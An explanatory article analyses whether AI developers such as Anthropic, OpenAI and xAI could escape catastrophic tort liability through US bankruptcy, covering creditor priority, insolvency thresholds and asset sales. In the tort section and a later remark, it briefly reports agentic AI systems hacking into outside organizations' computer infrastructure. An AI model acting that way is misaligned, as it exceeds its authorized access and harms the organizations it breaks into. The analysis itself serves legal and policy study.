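# Could an AI developer escape catastrophic liability through bankruptcy?

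## What would it mean to escape liability through bankruptcy?

Bankruptcy is the court procedure through which a company that cannot pay its debts either closes and shares out what it owns, or cuts its debts and carries on. An AI developer, meaning a company that trains and releases advanced AI models (a specialist firm or one arm of a larger group), could go bankrupt if one of its systems did tens or hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of harm and a court ordered it to pay. Catastrophic liability is legal responsibility for harm so large that paying in full would threaten the company's solvency. "Escaping" it through bankruptcy can mean several different things, some much worse than others. The legal background needed to tell them apart is mostly US law, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States, but other countries' systems share the basic pattern.

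### Who could sue, and for how much

Someone harmed by an AI system would usually bring a tort claim, a demand for compensation for wrongful harm. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview by Filan, the law professor Gabriel Weil describes torts as more or less everything you can sue a private party for apart from a broken contract, such as car accidents, a punch in the face, medical malpractice and injuries from defective products. The victim need never have dealt with the company, and this matters a lot in bankruptcy. A bank chooses to lend to an AI developer and can ask for collateral or a higher interest rate, but a tort victim does not choose to be owed money. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 agentic AI systems (ones that carry out tasks on their own over many steps) from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into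 outside organizations' computer infrastructure. An organization in that position could sue in tort even if it had never bought anything from the developer.

Courts usually award compensatory damages, a sum meant to leave the victim as well off as if the injury had never happened. A developer may owe far more than its share of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 injury in which a rich defendant is 1% at fault, a poorer one 98% and the victim 1%. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant, which is everything except the victim's own share. Under proportionate liability, the rich defendant owes $1,000. US states differ on which rule they use, and some apply joint and several liability only to a defendant who carries most of the fault. So if a criminal with no money uses an AI model to do billions of dollars of damage,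 the choice of rule may determine whether the developer's bill is manageable or ruinous.

Bankruptcy matters only once the developer owes the money, so the working assumption is that a court has found it liable. That is a big assumption for AI harm. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer that did all the standard safety testing would probably not be liable for negligence if someone then jailbroke the model (used prompts to get past its safeguards) and ran an enormous scam with it. Causation depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable, and *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that neither developer nor user can predict the particular way a model will fail. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects a developer to argue that a third party's misuse of the system broke the chain of causation. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), however, the developer's own negligence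 in building such an easily exploited tool may still support liability.

Jurors add some uncertainty about who would be held liable. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be sued or pay damages, and fault must be assigned to a company or a human. When Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 mock jurors scenarios of AI harm, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. After the researchers removed that option, part of the blame often shifted to the victim or the user, not only to the company.

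Plaintiffs are suing AI developers anyway. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting alone. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reported that judges would not extend Section 230 to chatbots. Technology companies have long relied on this federal law, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

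### What the owners stand to lose

A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large US companies, stockholders do not owe the corporation's debts unless they are liable through "their own conduct or acts" or the company's founding certificate makes them liable. This is called limited liability. An investor who put $10 million into an AI developer could lose that $10 million, but would ordinarily owe nothing more to the developer's victims.

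A person who runs a business without incorporating has no legal separation between personal and business assets. According to the U.S. Courts guide *Chapter 11*, a sole proprietor's bankruptcy includes both.

### Insolvency, liquidation and reorganization

A company is insolvent when its debts are greater than all its property "at a fair valuation", according to the federal Bankruptcy Code as quoted in USLegal's *Insolvent (Bankruptcy) Law and Legal Definition*. A separate federal statute on debts to the government, in the U.S. Code (2023), uses the same test and also presumes that a debtor who generally isn't paying debts as they fall due is insolvent. A developer with $80 billion of property and $20 billion of debts is solvent, but a court order to pay $100 billion would make it insolvent.

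An AI start-up's assets are hard to value. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that they consist mostly of algorithms, brand, know-how and skilled staff, which are hard to sell once a company has failed. The disaster that creates the debt could also wreck the brand, so the company's assets may lose value just as its liabilities grow.

U.S. Courts' *Process* describes Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code as liquidation, in which a trustee takes over the company's property, turns it into cash and pays the creditors. These payments are subject to the rights of secured creditors, the lenders with a claim on particular assets. Businesses use Chapter 7 to "liquidate and terminate", according to U.S. Courts' *Chapter 7*. A creditor without collateral has to file a claim to get a share. Individuals usually receive a discharge, the legal cancellation of debts that bankruptcy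 leaves unpaid, but companies do not, as FindLaw's *Bankruptcy* points out. Victims' unpaid claims against a company therefore survive, but they are worth very little because the company has nothing left.

Chapter 11 reorganization usually aims to keep the business alive. Filing triggers the automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits and collection against the company, so even victims who were about to enforce a judgment must wait with the other creditors. For the first 120 days, which the court can extend to 18 months, only the company may propose a plan for paying its creditors. Creditors vote on the plan in classes. A class accepts if the creditors voting yes hold at least two-thirds of the money owed and are more than half in number. If a plan gives some creditors less than their full rights, the judge cannot approve it unless at least one class of those creditors has accepted it, not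 counting company insiders. Approval generally discharges the company's earlier debts, except for what the plan promises. A Chapter 11 plan can also liquidate the company, in which case the company gets no discharge, according to the U.S. Courts guide.

### Judgment-proof

The standard term for a company in this position is "judgment-proof". FindLaw's *Judgment-Proof* gives the everyday legal meaning, which is someone from whom a creditor can recover nothing, perhaps because the person has no property or keeps it out of the court's reach. Economists use the term more broadly. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) applies it to any party that cannot pay in full what a court has found it liable for. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm is judgment-proof in this sense, because they cannot pay the other $70,000. They will treat the accident as if it had cost $30,000, which may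 weaken their motive to prevent it.

Shavell's definition of "judgment-proof" is the useful one for AI developers because it is a matter of degree. Trout judged from 2025 finances that Alphabet or Microsoft could almost certainly absorb a sudden $20 billion liability and that several AI start-ups plausibly could not. But every company is judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. In the interview with Filan, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At the roughly $10 million per life that US regulators use, the damage would be $10 trillion. Tort awards per death tend to be somewhat lower, but Weil still expects most of the damage to be unrecoverable.

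### Four things people call escape

Take a made-up developer whose assets would sell for $30 billion, and victims to whom a court has awarded $100 billion.

If the developer has no other creditors, the victims get everything it has, which is 30 cents for each dollar of harm. The other $70 billion of harm goes uncompensated because the developer's assets have run out.

The victims receive less if the developer also owes $20 billion to banks, secured by its chips and data centers, and $25 billion to suppliers and landlords. The banks are paid first because they hold collateral. The victims share the remaining $10 billion with the suppliers and landlords, and get 8 cents on the dollar. The company has still handed over all it had, but most of it went to other creditors.

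Or suppose the developer files under Chapter 11, and the plan pays the victims the same $8 billion and cancels the other $92 billion. (Whether a court can cancel the claims of people the company has harmed is a separate question.) The business keeps running, and five years later it is worth $300 billion. Unless the plan gave the victims shares, they have no claim on any of that value.

The fourth possibility involves wealth held outside the company. The developer might have paid its shareholders $40 billion before the disaster, or it might belong to a parent company worth $2 trillion. Limited liability would ordinarily restrict victims to the developer's own assets.

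Only the cancelled claims and the owners' sheltered wealth are escapes in a strong sense. In both cases, money that could pay the victims exists or will exist, but a legal rule leaves it with the company or with people who profited from it. In a plain shortfall, there is no such money. A judge cannot distribute $100 billion from a company worth $30 billion, and abolishing bankruptcy would not help, because the first victims to sue would collect everything and the rest would get nothing. Competing creditors are a harder case to classify, because the money exists but goes to others the company owed, and the owners get nothing either way.

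None of this is much comfort to the victims, who receive eight cents on the dollar whether or not anyone has escaped liability.

The line between weak and strong escape is also blurry in practice. Shareholders who have already collected as owners may collect again as creditors, ahead of the victims, if they lent to the company against collateral. A company can also pay out its assets before it files for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy law can reverse some of these payments. The U.S. Courts guide describes "avoiding" powers that can force the return of payments the company made in the 90 days before filing, or within a year if the money went to insiders such as directors and officers. State law often reaches back further. Dividends paid long before the disaster are much harder to recover.

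### Company, business, shareholders, managers

"The developer" covers a company, its business, its shareholders and its managers, and bankruptcy can treat each of them differently.

The company is the legal person that owes the money, and in Chapter 7 it is liquidated. Its shareholders are paid last, so if its debts exceed its assets they should expect to lose their stake, but they owe nothing more.

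Managers often fare better in bankruptcy than one might expect. In Chapter 11, existing managers normally stay in control as the "debtor in possession". An outside trustee replaces them in only a small number of cases, for causes such as fraud, incompetence or gross mismanagement. The executives who released the harmful model could therefore draft the plan to pay its victims. Delaware also lets a company's charter excuse its directors from paying the company damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Such a provision removes a claim the company might otherwise have pursued for its creditors' benefit.

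An AI developer's business, including its models, its customers and the people who know how to build the next version, can outlive the company. A trustee can sell the business and give the proceeds to the creditors, which is a good result for the victims if the price is fair. But a large part of an AI business is its staff, who cannot be sold. Trout notes that California, where much of this workforce is employed, does not enforce non-compete clauses. The researchers could resign soon after the judgment and join a rival or start a new firm. The victims would then hold claims against a company that had lost its most valuable asset, and creditors would have received nothing for it.

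## How do an AI developer's means compare with the harm it could cause?

The hypothetical developer with $30 billion of assets was fairly modest by the standards of late 2026, when Anthropic alone reported having more than $120 billion on hand. Other developers earn a few million dollars a year. A large enough liability would bankrupt any company, so it helps to know roughly how much each developer could bear. Comparing their means with a few fixed amounts of harm makes this easier to judge.

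### Four sizes of harm

The smallest liability considered here is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a copyright suit by authors. A California judge gave the deal preliminary approval, and Semafor reported that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. The settlement equalled about 5% of the $32 billion that Anthropic had raised from investors by then.

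The next size up is $20 billion, which Trout took to be the most that commercial insurers could cover for a single company. The largest property and liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and a few companies combine several of them. Trout therefore based the figure on the insurance market, not on any disaster that an AI system might cause.

Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005. Much of that was property damage, which courts routinely compensate, so it is a fair comparison for the harm from an event such as a long attack on a power grid.

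A pandemic is at the top of the scale of harm. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, roughly half in lost output and the rest in the value of lost lives and health. A developer liable for an engineered pandemic would probably not owe the full cost, because US courts often refuse to compensate people whose only loss is financial, such as a restaurant owner who had to close. But even a tenth would be $1.6 trillion.

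Developers acknowledge that harm of the two larger sizes is possible. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards are "incomplete". But companies have a legal motive to list every risk they can think of before they sell shares, since investors may sue over the ones they leave out, so these warnings are little evidence of how likely such harm is.

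### What Anthropic has

Those warnings come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and 10. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19.

According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) close reading of the filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The amount on hand is six and a half times Trout's $20 billion. The copyright settlement, which once looked large, would be about 1% of the amount on hand.

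Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but its cash flow over the same months was positive by $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the gap to the company's convertible notes, a form of debt that converts into shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash.

Anthropic's operating results were close to break-even. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, citing the first amendment. Mowshowitz put the growth over the previous quarter at 45%, which implies second-quarter revenue of a little under $12 billion. But Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion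 on short-term computing power. It has almost no current profits from which to pay a huge judgment.

Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion in its share offering, the largest ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under the second amendment to its filing, the company was selling about 97% of the shares on offer and existing holders the rest, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) reported. If that proportion held in the final sale, about $79 billion went to the company before fees. Anthropic may therefore have held around $200 billion by the end of November, less whatever it had spent since the first filing, and could have paid for all of Katrina's damage.

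Anthropic would have trouble staying in business after paying $125 billion to disaster victims. Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Rijo gives $895.4 billion from the amended filing a week later. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. These commitments are for future purchases, unlike a bank loan already spent, and Anthropic expects growth to cover them. But after such a payment it might be unable to meet them, and the suppliers would then have claims that compete with the victims'.

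Insurance would not fill much of the gap. Anthropic warned in the filing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, a passage that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picked out. The arithmetic supports the warning. By Trout's figures, all US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which also has to stand behind the country's houses, cars and factories. A $16 trillion harm is more than fourteen times as large. (Insurers are also writing AI out of ordinary business policies, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes.)

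### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's finances are harder to assess, because the public learns about them mostly through press reports of what the company tells investors. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). It has since put off any listing until 2027.

OpenAI is reportedly growing fast while losing a lot of money. In 2025 it spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue rose nearly 50% in three months, to $10 billion (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*), but its operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Early in November it reportedly raised $11 billion, about one quarter's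 operating loss (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The money may last longer than a quarter, because operating losses include some non-cash costs, such as paying staff in shares.

OpenAI also owns few things that a bankruptcy trustee could sell. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no debt as of June and that its capital spending was only $46 million a quarter. A company that runs some of the world's largest AI models while buying so little equipment must be getting most of its computing from others. No lenders stood ahead of victims in June, but victims could not count on a stock of data centers and chips to cover their claims.

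The third big specialist, Elon Musk's xAI, had annualized revenue of only about $100 million when Trout examined it. He still judged it much better able to pay than a company with so little revenue would normally be, for two reasons. The Colossus supercomputer's 200,000 chips were worth roughly $4 billion, though Trout could not tell whether xAI owned them. Musk, the world's richest man, also backed the company and had a fortune of about $374 billion.

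The second reason is weak. Limited liability protects Musk as a shareholder, so victims would have to rely on him choosing to pay. It also protects SpaceX, which now owns xAI and raised $75 billion in a share sale in June 2026, according to CBS News. Victims can count on that money only if SpaceX itself is liable.

### The $20 billion test a year later

Trout published his answers to the $20 billion question in December 2025, relying mostly on figures from the middle of that year. He was confident about Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon because each had net assets and revenue both in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a market value in the trillions. He thought any one of these facts was nearly enough to settle the question.

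He found insolvency "very plausible" for the start-ups. Their annualized revenue ranged from under $10 million at Imbue to about $2 billion at Anthropic, and none of them made a profit. Anthropic was a possible exception because it might raise more money. He thought OpenAI was in a similar position because it lacked the cash to pay at once but had investors who might supply it. Those investors might instead rush to collect any collateral and sell their shares.

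Anthropic is no longer in that group. Its revenue in one quarter of 2026 was more than eight times the annual rate available to Trout, and it could pay $20 billion from cash and have more than $100 billion left. OpenAI's ability to pay has improved less. Investors' valuation of the company rose from $300 billion to $1.25 trillion, but its losses grew too. Trout cited projections that OpenAI could lose as much as $14 billion in all of 2026, and its operating losses in the second and third quarters alone were $21 billion. It could probably still raise $20 billion from investors in ordinary times, but those conditions would not hold if it faced such a claim.

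The test is still nearly impossible for the small firms to pass. Even if their revenue had grown tenfold since 2025, Mistral and Cohere would each take in at most $1 billion a year.

A developer that easily passes the test at $20 billion may still be judgment-proof for the disasters that worry people most. Trout wanted to know whether insurance could make developers better able to pay, so he set his threshold at the largest sum that insurers might cover. Hurricane Katrina caused six times that much damage. Trout concluded that other pressures, such as the race for market share, distort how much care developers take more than inability to pay does.

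### A trillion-dollar valuation is not a trillion dollars

A $125 billion judgment against a company worth $1.25 trillion can look survivable because it equals only 10% of the company's valuation.

A valuation is the latest price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. The company itself has received only what investors paid it for new shares, which in Anthropic's case is somewhere above $200 billion over its whole life. The valuation is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny used the price range that Anthropic set in early November to calculate a value between $916 billion and $1.24 trillion, depending on whether one counts shares promised to staff. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) put the top of the same range at $1.4 trillion and reported that people had floated $2 trillion only weeks earlier. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50,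 which briefly put the company above $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that they closed at just over $97, a fall of about 13% within a day, without any catastrophe.

Still, a valuation is worth something to victims, because a developer can sell new shares and use the money to pay them. Investors will buy those shares only if the business that remains after the disaster is worth more than the bill. This gives a simple break-even point. If a company was worth *V* beforehand, net of its ordinary debts, and owes *L* to victims, it becomes insolvent once its value, leaving the new claims aside, has fallen by more than the fraction 1 − *L*/*V*. Take *V* as $1.25 trillion, about the figure for both OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026:

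- With a bill of $20 billion, the value would have to fall by more than 98%.
- With $125 billion, by more than 90%.
- With $500 billion, by more than 60%.
- With $1 trillion, by more than 20%.

The margins in the first two cases are less comfortable than they look, because whatever increases *L* also reduces *V*. Customers can move to a rival's model, and many would want to be seen doing so. A court or regulator might order the harmful model off the market, which could eliminate most of a specialist developer's revenue. Researchers can leave, and suppliers who used to give credit may ask for payment up front. New investors would not know how many more claims to expect, which may deter them more than the known liability.

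A developer would also have to raise the money quickly. Anthropic raised its record $81.3 billion while investors were enthusiastic. To cover a Katrina-sized judgment with new shares, a developer would need to raise about 50% more than that while the news was full of reports about the people it had harmed. So a company can be solvent, in the sense that a patient buyer would pay more for it than it owes, and still be unable to pay its debts.

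Trout expects high variance among the start-ups and suggests that a major AI disaster could set off a bust across the industry. Rivals that might otherwise have bought the failed developer's business, with the proceeds going to its victims, would then be short of money themselves.

An alarming incident does not always scare investors away. They valued OpenAI at $852 billion in June 2026 and $1.25 trillion in November, in the same year that its agents broke into other organizations' computers. But that incident did not leave OpenAI with a bill on the scale considered here, so it is weak evidence of what investors would do after a disaster that killed people or shut down a region's power.

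### Alphabet, the specialists and the small developers

Besides its size, a diversified group has the advantage that much of its value doesn't depend on the product that caused the harm. Alphabet earns most of its money from businesses such as search advertising, and most advertisers would keep buying ads after a disaster caused by one of its AI models. Its value would still fall, but it could sell its data centers or borrow against them, and its profits are large enough to pay a judgment over several years. Alphabet would probably survive a $125 billion bill, though its shareholders would suffer badly. Survival would stop being likely somewhere in the high hundreds of billions. This assumes that the whole group is liable, rather than one subsidiary with few assets.

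OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so after an AI disaster everything they own other than cash would lose value at once. The two companies currently differ in how much cash they hold. Anthropic's cash would keep its value after a disaster, but victims could collect it only if they reached it before the company spent it.

Small developers can cause harm far out of proportion to their means, especially if they release open-weight models, whose numerical parameters are published so that anyone can download and run them. The developer may earn little or nothing from most of those users, and it cannot recall the model once copies are in circulation. The damage a model can do depends on its capabilities and who has it, neither of which has much to do with the developer's finances. Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, had revenue of about $30 million a year when Trout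 wrote. A liability the size of Anthropic's copyright settlement would have been fifty times that revenue.

The table gives rough odds of insolvency by size of harm, assuming a court has held the developer liable for the full amount and nobody rescues it.

| Amount owed to victims | Diversified group such as Alphabet | Anthropic | OpenAI | Small or open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
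| $20 billion | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Plausible | Almost certain |
| $125 billion | Unlikely | Plausible | Likely | Certain |
| $1 trillion | Plausible | Almost certain | Almost certain | Certain |
| $16 trillion | Certain | Certain | Certain | Certain |

The middle rows are the least certain because they depend on how investors would behave after an event with no close precedent. They could also go out of date quickly. Anthropic, at $20 billion, would have been near the bottom of the scale in mid-2025. It is near the top now, and a bad year could move it back down.

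Neither Alphabet nor Anthropic could fully compensate the victims of a $16 trillion disaster. If Alphabet were worth $3 trillion and sold for that price the day after the disaster, victims would receive about 19 cents for each dollar of harm. If Anthropic had $200 billion in cash, they would receive a little over one cent.

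## Who is paid first when the developer is insolvent?

The estimates that victims would recover 19 cents on the dollar from Alphabet and one cent from Anthropic are best cases, because they assume that victims are the only creditors. An insolvent developer would also owe money to some mix of banks, landlords, chip owners, cloud companies, employees and tax authorities. The Bankruptcy Code ranks these debts, and a creditor usually gets nothing until everyone ranked higher has collected in full. Tort victims rank fairly low, and at an AI developer they would share their rank with suppliers whose contracts run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

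### From the banks to the shareholders

Secured creditors collect first, but only up to the value of their collateral. Suppose a bank lent $20 billion against chips that would now sell for $12 billion. Under section 506 of the Bankruptcy Code, the bank has a secured claim for $12 billion and an ordinary unsecured claim for the other $8 billion, which competes with the victims' claims (Senate report printed with section 506 in the U.S. Code, 2023). A creditor that also owes the developer money can have a similar advantage. For example, cloud companies sell access to AI developers' models and pass on part of the revenue. If a cloud company owes the developer $3 billion and the developer owes it $10 billion, the cloud company can usually keep the $3 billion, and the Code treats its claim as secured for that amount.

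The costs of the bankruptcy case come next. Section 503 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, *Allowance of administrative expenses*, covers the "actual, necessary costs and expenses of preserving the estate", which is everything the company owns when it files. These costs include lawyers' fees and wages for staff who keep working. Under a Chapter 11 plan, the company has to pay them in full on the day the plan takes effect, according to DailyDAC's *Administrative Expense Claims*.

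For an AI developer that keeps serving customers during the case, the largest of these costs would probably be computing. The law firm Pillsbury reports that most courts presume this high rank for rent that falls due after the filing and before the company gives up the lease. For leased equipment, which would include chips, the company must make every scheduled payment from the sixtieth day after filing, as Pillsbury explains in a discussion of aircraft leases. Inter Capital's *Meet the Father of Claude* reports that Anthropic's contract for SpaceX's Colossus clusters costs $1.25 billion a month, so keeping it through a six-month case would cost $7.5 billion. Revenue might cover that in normal times, but Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its computing contracts bind it (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If customers left faster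 than the company could cut its computing, the difference would come out of the victims' money.

Section 507 of the Bankruptcy Code then gives certain unsecured debts priority over the rest. These include recent wages up to $10,000 per employee (before inflation adjustments), contributions to benefit plans, some consumer deposits and recent taxes, all of which would be small next to a catastrophic liability. The only injury claims with priority are for death or injury caused by a debtor who was driving or boating while drunk or on drugs, so someone injured by an AI system would have no priority.

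That leaves most victims among the general unsecured creditors, along with suppliers, holders of unsecured notes and anyone whose contract the company has broken. Under section 726 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, *Distribution of property of the estate*, they each receive the same percentage of what the company owes them, which can be zero. Proskauer's *Navigating a Tenant's Bankruptcy* warns landlords that general unsecured claims often "get wiped-out".

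A creditor needs a claim with a dollar amount to share in the money. A supplier's contract may state the amount owed, but a person exposed to a toxin may not know for years how ill they will become. Section 502 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, *Allowance of claims or interests*, requires the court to estimate an uncertain claim when waiting for the exact figure would unduly delay the case. Creditors who file late generally rank behind those who filed on time. In a liquidation, victims who learned of the case too late to file on time keep their rank if they file while there is still money to distribute.

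Punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, rank lower still in a liquidation. So do fines and penalties, except for any part that compensates for an actual financial loss. The Senate report on section 726 says such claims collect only from a surplus that would otherwise go back to the debtor, and an insolvent company has none. This rule helps victims as a group, because without it the first hundred plaintiffs to reach a jury could win $50 billion in punitive damages and take a large share of the money from people who had not yet had a trial. The rule applies directly only in Chapter 7, but it affects Chapter 11 cases too, because a plan must give each creditor who votes against it at least as much as a liquidation would.

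Investors who say the company misled them also rank behind the victims. Under section 510(b) of the Bankruptcy Code (*11 USC 510*), a claim for damages from buying common stock has the same rank as the stock itself. Kerins (2016) explains that Congress chose this rule because shareholders, unlike creditors, accepted the risk of insolvency in exchange for a chance at profit. The rule could matter a great deal after an AI disaster, because shareholders' claims could be several times larger than those of the people harmed. If a developer worth $1.25 trillion lost 80% of its value, its shareholders would lose $1 trillion, and some would sue over what the company's disclosures left out. Section 510(c) also lets a court lower the rank of a creditor's claim if that creditor's misconduct hurt other creditors, as Jones Day's *Judgment Claim and Lien Securing It Were Properly Subordinated Under Section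 510(b)* (2022) describes.

Holders of convertible notes share an insolvent developer's assets with victims, but once their notes convert into stock, they are paid only after the victims. Amazon's $8.0 billion of Anthropic notes were converting into preferred stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Mowshowitz regarded Anthropic's notes as effectively converted by October 2026. Anthropic's move to the stock market was therefore good for any future victims, even apart from the cash it raised.

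Shareholders are paid last. The American Bankruptcy Institute notes that a Chapter 11 plan can depart from the standard order within limits. Under the most important limit, the absolute priority rule, shareholders can't keep their stake on account of their old shares if a class of unsecured creditors votes against a plan that doesn't pay it in full. Victims can use that vote to bargain for shares in the reorganized company.

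### What the developer actually owns

The developer's own cash is the best asset for victims because it doesn't need a buyer and, if no lender has a lien on it, it goes into the common pool. Anthropic's cash is the main reason its victims could expect any payment.

Most of the machines Anthropic uses belong to other companies, and it also rents its buildings and power. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Some of its chips come from a company set up to buy them from Google and lease them to Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors, that company carries about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by the chip designer Broadcom.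 If Anthropic stopped paying, the chip company could take back the chips and rent them to somebody else, and its lenders could claim on Broadcom's guarantee. Anthropic's victims would have no claim on the chips, and the chip company could compete with them for Anthropic's remaining assets by seeking damages for the broken lease.

A billion dollars of liability insurance is worth more to victims than a billion dollars of the company's cash, which they would have to share with other creditors. The policy belongs to the company, but it pays only people with covered claims, so courts often keep the proceeds away from lenders and suppliers.

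### Selling the model weights

A developer's weights (its models' numerical parameters) could be its most valuable asset after cash. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* explains that the law commonly protects them, if at all, as trade secrets. That protection requires the company to take reasonable steps to keep them secret, which is harder after it has cut its security budget and lost staff. An open-weight developer has published its weights, so it can't sell them as a trade secret.

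*Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) found virtually no cases that offer guidance on these questions. The best-known AI bankruptcy, that of Builder.ai in 2025, was mostly about alleged fraud and exaggerated claims of AI capability. Most legal writing also concerns start-ups that build on somebody else's model, and *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, 2026) deliberately excludes companies that develop and run their own. Ownership should be simpler for those companies, since nobody else's license governs the base model, but pricing their assets is a harder problem than ownership.

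No sensible buyer would pay more for the weights than it would cost to train an equally good model, or more than it could earn from them before a better model came out. Both amounts fall quickly. Suppose a model would earn its buyer $10 billion, spread evenly over the year before it became obsolete. If the sale took nine months, only about $2.5 billion of those earnings would be left. The disaster could also have reduced what the model would earn.

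A trustee or the company's managers would probably sell the weights under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which allows a quick sale during the case, often free of earlier claims. The buyer might get less than it hoped for, because training data may come with licenses that forbid transfer, and user records come with privacy promises. In 23andMe's 2025 bankruptcy, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened over the sale of customers' genetic data, and the court held that state privacy laws still applied. Baker Donelson also points out that a licensee of trade-secret weights can probably keep its rights even if the developer abandons the contract, so a cloud company might be able to go on using a model that the buyer wanted exclusively.

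Where the developer files for bankruptcy also matters. Morgan Lewis notes that courts in the federal circuits that include Delaware and California apply a strict test, which can stop a company from keeping a nonexclusive license without the licensor's consent, even if the company only wants to continue using the license itself. A publisher that licensed its articles for training the model could then charge a high price for that consent.

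The proceeds might not reach the common pool, because lenders sometimes take a security interest in weights. Baker Donelson warns lenders that weights may not fit standard descriptions of collateral. Such a mismatch can help victims, because the trustee can often set aside a security interest if the paperwork is defective, and the lender then has to share the proceeds with the other unsecured creditors.

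### What suppliers can claim for abandoned contracts

Section 365 of the Code lets a bankrupt company choose which of its unfinished contracts to keep. To keep a contract, it must make up missed payments and perform in full. If it abandons one, which the Code calls rejection, this counts as a breach, and section 502(g) treats the resulting damages claim as if it had arisen before the filing. A supplier whose contract is rejected therefore becomes a general unsecured creditor, and a cloud company's claim for revenue it expected to earn in 2031 ranks equally with a victim's claim for hospital bills.

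In Chapter 11 the company's existing managers normally choose which contracts to keep, subject to the court's approval. Suppliers whose contracts they keep are paid in full, while those whose contracts they reject get the same few cents on the dollar as the victims. Managers who want the business to survive will favor the suppliers it needs to run its models.

Anthropic's computing commitments were somewhere between $800 billion and $900 billion in late 2026, but rejecting all of them in bankruptcy would create smaller claims, because a supplier can generally claim only what it loses. Its loss is reduced by the cost it saves by not providing the service and by what it can earn from selling the capacity to another customer. Exit clauses can also limit claims. The SpaceX contract could run to $45 billion by May 2029, but Inter Capital reports that either side can leave on 90 days' notice, which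 suggests a claim nearer $4 billion. Anthropic's promise to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years could produce a far larger claim.

A supplier's losses depend on whether other customers want the computing power. While it is scarce, a cloud company could find a new customer in days and lose little. But if the disaster caused an industry-wide bust, there would be little demand for hundreds of thousands of spare chips, so suppliers' claims would be largest when victims' claims were also largest.

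Here is a hypothetical developer in liquidation, with $100 billion of assets. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Creditor | Developer owes | Creditor receives | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured lenders | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Costs of the case | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Priority debts | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Compute suppliers | 100 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Unsecured noteholders | 20 | 3.5 | 17.6 |
| Tort victims | 300 | 52.9 | 17.6 |
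| Punitive damages, investors' claims, shareholders | any amount | 0 | 0 |

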